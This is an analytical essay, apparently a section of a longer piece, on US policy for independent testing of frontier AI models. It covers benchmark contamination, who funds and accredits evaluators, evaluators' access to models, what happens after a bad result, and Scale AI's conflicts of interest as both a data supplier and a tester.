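### Why frontier models are hard to test

Professional model testers support the diagnosis. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes some of their difficulties, including that tests become less useful over time. One expert in the article points out that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may have trained their models on it. A buyer who sees only the score can't tell a capable model from one that was trained on the questions.

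Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. Each flaw would also lose much of its value for testing once it became public.

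One frontier developer dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. This would be cheaper, but it could mean letting the model look for weaknesses in software that other people rely on.

Fuelle had raised some related problems a year earlier in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, written with Courtney Lang, who is also a fellow at the GeoTech Center (Fuelle and Lang, 2025). They asked governments to support better testing frameworks, more consistent reporting of results and a larger supply of trustworthy test data. They also warned against overfitting, where a model does well on familiar material but fails on new material.

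They wanted "globally recognized, consensus-based" tests. Shared tests would let a developer use one set of results in several countries. But consensus is slow, as the first European AI standard showed, and a benchmark can become useless long before countries agree on it. Governments could probably agree on how to run and report tests, and leave the questions to people who can replace them quickly.

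The July 2025 article presents testing mainly as a way to get more organisations to adopt AI. The September 2026 title, which refers to AI "sprinting past human control", has a much more alarmed tone, although an editor may have written it.

### Her views on state and federal law

Before she called for a national system, Fuelle encouraged the states to act. In August 2024, she spoke at the annual summit of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) in Louisville, Kentucky. According to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024), she praised the model of Colorado, which had recently passed a law on high-risk AI, and urged lawmakers elsewhere to go ahead with guardrails for consumers. She compared AI with social media, where "too many things were broken" before anyone dealt with the risks.

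She mainly argued that rules help businesses. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers explore AI benefits, risks at national summit* quotes her as saying that "businesses need certainty", which requires standards that a company can say it has met. NCSL's *Balancing Act* (2024) quotes her as adding that this especially helps small and medium-sized companies, which need to know "what the rules of play are". The same page discloses that Credo AI, her employer at the time, sponsored NCSL's foundation.

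The weak point in this argument is that a law gives businesses certainty only if they expect it to last, and Colorado's was in doubt within weeks. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly on 17 May 2024. Eleven days later, Gamboa and Fuelle (2024), in *Understanding Colorado's AI Act*, told companies that they "should not delay" in preparing for it. In June, Polis wrote that the state would overhaul the law, because companies had complained that it was too burdensome. The state postponed it the following year.

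The law also shows that a state can regulate high-risk AI without requiring independent testing. Suppose the bank from the earlier example uses the CV-screening tool in Colorado. Under the law as Polis signed it, neither the bank nor the software company has to hire an outside assessor. The software company must give the bank a summary of the data it used, the tool's known limitations and how it evaluated performance. The bank must assess the tool's impact, tell applicants about the tool and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

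A California bill, SB 1047, went further. Fuelle told the legislators in Louisville that it would require third-party testing of large models, a way to shut them down and a yearly certification of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. She describes the bill in the remarks NCSL quotes but does not endorse it, so the remarks are not evidence that she wanted such testing to be compulsory.

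Her own support for outside checks is clearer in a post for Credo AI a few months later. In *Charting the Course for AI Policy*, Fuelle (2025) listed "independent evaluation" among seven principles for companies, separately from a company's own tests, but didn't define it. She also called the seven principles "common ground" among laws and standards. This somewhat overstates the agreement on independent evaluation, since Colorado didn't require an outside assessor and the EU didn't require one for most high-risk systems.

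In the same post, Fuelle told companies not to expect "100% regulatory alignment" between jurisdictions. Much of the technology industry instead wants federal preemption, in which a national law would override state AI laws, because it fears a patchwork of rules. Fuelle and Lang describe this fear in their 2025 article but don't take a side. They also report that state proposals had lost momentum by then, with a veto in Virginia and a much weaker law in Texas.

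Fuelle has made no known statement that settles whether she supports preemption. Her speech in Louisville suggests that she preferred state laws to no laws at a time when Congress had passed nothing comparable, but she could still want a federal law to replace them. Her signed writing on Congress provides little further evidence. *Senator Schumer AI Insight Forum* (Gamboa and Fuelle, 2023) covers the Senate's plan for comprehensive AI legislation and Navrina Singh's contribution to it, but the requests in Singh's statement were Credo AI's.

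### What the United States has now

Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. A year later, an executive order set up a voluntary framework for government testing, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

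Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies are therefore choosing auditors before they have the standards. This may be reasonable, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. But, as with New York's audits of hiring tools, nobody can know how useful these audits will be without knowing the criteria.

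### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists published a competing proposal a week after Fuelle and Pan's article. It calls for an independent clearinghouse to provide, in the words of the proposal's title, "accreditation, funding, and independence" for AI assurance.

An evaluator paid by a developer may lose its contract to a more lenient competitor if it reports a serious danger. If a clearinghouse held the money and assigned the evaluators, the developer could no longer punish an unwelcome finding so easily. But if the clearinghouse relied on voluntary payments from developers, they could pressure it instead of the evaluator, so a compulsory fee or public money would be safer.

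Accreditation would show a bank or a regulator which evaluators are competent. But established evaluators would have a strong interest in helping to write the requirements, and could make them hard for new competitors to meet.

Another design would have the government do the assessments. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 Institute for Security and Technology commentary on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, questions the plan to build a market of private assessors from nothing. It argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers.

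The small number of frontier developers is a strong argument for government testing. If five companies buy nearly all the testing of frontier models, an evaluator that offends one of them loses a fifth of its possible customers. A government agency doesn't depend on them for business. The argument is much weaker for ordinary AI products, because no agency could test every CV-screening tool, credit model and chatbot on the market. A national system could sensibly use government testers for a handful of frontier models and accredited private assessors for the rest.

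But government testers need to be checked too. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a criticism of Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarking of frontier models. The order combines setting the standards with verifying models against them, so no outside expert can catch errors. It also gives no criteria for becoming a "trusted partner".

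The proposed remedy is for the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors of the evaluation standards. These research organisations work for the government under long-term arrangements but are not government agencies. They would depend less on AI developers than commercial evaluators do, but they would not be very independent of the Department, which buys AI itself and may want a particular model to pass.

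### What evaluators can see

An independent evaluator with poor access may still miss a problem. Someone who can only type questions into a finished model may find that it refuses to help with a cyberattack, but they need a version without the usual safeguards to find out how dangerous it would be if a user got around the refusals. The evaluator also needs records of the training data to check whether the developer trained the model on the test.

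Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this access. A leaked model or list of training data could help competitors and criminals. Secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and vetted staff can reduce the risk, but they add to the cost and may exclude smaller evaluators.

Some evaluators told Axios that third-party testing should happen during a model's training. Early testing leaves more time to fix problems. It can also reveal dangers before the developer's own staff start using the model, which a test just before public release can't do. But a model changes throughout training, so evaluators would have to repeat their tests and the developer would have to give them access for months.

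Under the partnership with the AI Safety Institute that Scale AI announced in 2025, testing is voluntary and developers keep much of the control. They would be able to take the new tests once and share the results with AI safety institutes in other countries "if desired". A developer could therefore withhold a bad result, and the test would then give those institutes no assurance. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are useful to measure but don't by themselves show whether a model is safe.

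### What happens after a bad result

Even compulsory testing may have little effect if the developer can ignore the result. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block a release. The developer could also release the model after a deadline, even if CAISI had not finished its evaluation.

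If the deadline were 30 days and a thorough evaluation took 45, the developer could release the model with a third of the work undone without breaking any rule. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A deadline protects developers from indefinite delays, but it would be better to let CAISI extend it when early results are worrying.

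An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that Congress should go further by solving two separate problems: creating an evaluator and creating the legal authority to act on its findings. Without that authority, the government has to use emergency powers meant for something else. If it has the authority but no credible evaluator, it might restrict a model for reasons unrelated to tested risks.

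The proposed power is narrow. The government would have to put its decision in writing, keep any restriction proportionate and within strict time limits, and defend it in court, bearing the burden of proof throughout. Going through Congress also has a legal purpose, because courts may refuse to let an agency decide questions of great economic and political importance without clear permission from Congress.

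This seems to be the most complete solution, but also the hardest to pass. Publishing the results would be milder. A bank could then refuse to buy a model that did badly, but publication would do less to protect outsiders, because a customer who finds a model useful may not care that it could also help someone attack a power station.

### Scale AI as supplier and tester

Scale AI, Fuelle's current employer, would be an obvious candidate for work in a national assurance system. The company says that the United States "urgently needs a new AI Evaluation Framework" to gain independent insight into the most important risks. The position in the summary of Fuelle and Pan's article is similar.

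Scale AI already works with CAISI under a partnership that began in February 2025. Scale AI builds the benchmarks and runs the technical tests, while the government provides subject expertise and interprets the results for policy and standards. The company says it has run similar arrangements with South Korea, the United Kingdom and other governments. It presented itself as the AI Safety Institute's first independent model evaluator.

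Scale AI counts as a third party when it tests other companies' models, but it is not fully independent because it also sells training data to AI developers. It may hesitate to embarrass a customer. A developer that buys its data might also gain an advantage on its tests, even if nobody intends this, because Scale AI's idea of a good answer could shape both the data and the tests.

Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI is a more direct conflict of interest. Meta is one of the six companies that must hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and if it chose Scale AI, few people would regard the audit as independent. Competitors that hired Scale AI would have to let a company nearly half owned by Meta examine their unreleased models.

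The counterargument is that good evaluators need industry experience. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know where it is likely to fail or how a developer could inflate its score. Canal's benchmark also shows that a serious test can take specialised knowledge and a lot of money. Scale AI has worked with leading developers since 2023, and a rule excluding every firm with commercial ties to the industry would probably exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

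This is a good reason to use companies like Scale AI, but not to let them decide what to test. Leaving the interpretation to CAISI is a useful but limited safeguard, because officials can question a result that looks too good but have nothing to interpret if a test was never run. The Federation of American Scientists advises the Department of Defense to run its own tests and to continue them after it has bought a system. That advice would suit CAISI too. CAISI could choose the risks and write some of the tests itself, and pay contractors to build and run the rest.

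Readers also need to know whom the advocates of testing work for. The Atlantic Council's profile of Fuelle gives her position at Scale AI, but the note at the end of her 2025 article with Lang lists only her fellowship. The case for a national system doesn't depend on her, since the Federation of American Scientists also wants more independent evaluation. Her employer's interest matters more for details such as whether a company that sells training data may test its own customers' models. A rule that barred Scale AI from testing Meta's models would be simple to write and would deprive the country of little expertise. Extending the ban to all of Scale AI's customers could prevent it from testing many frontier models, since by its own account its clients include the world's leading model builders.
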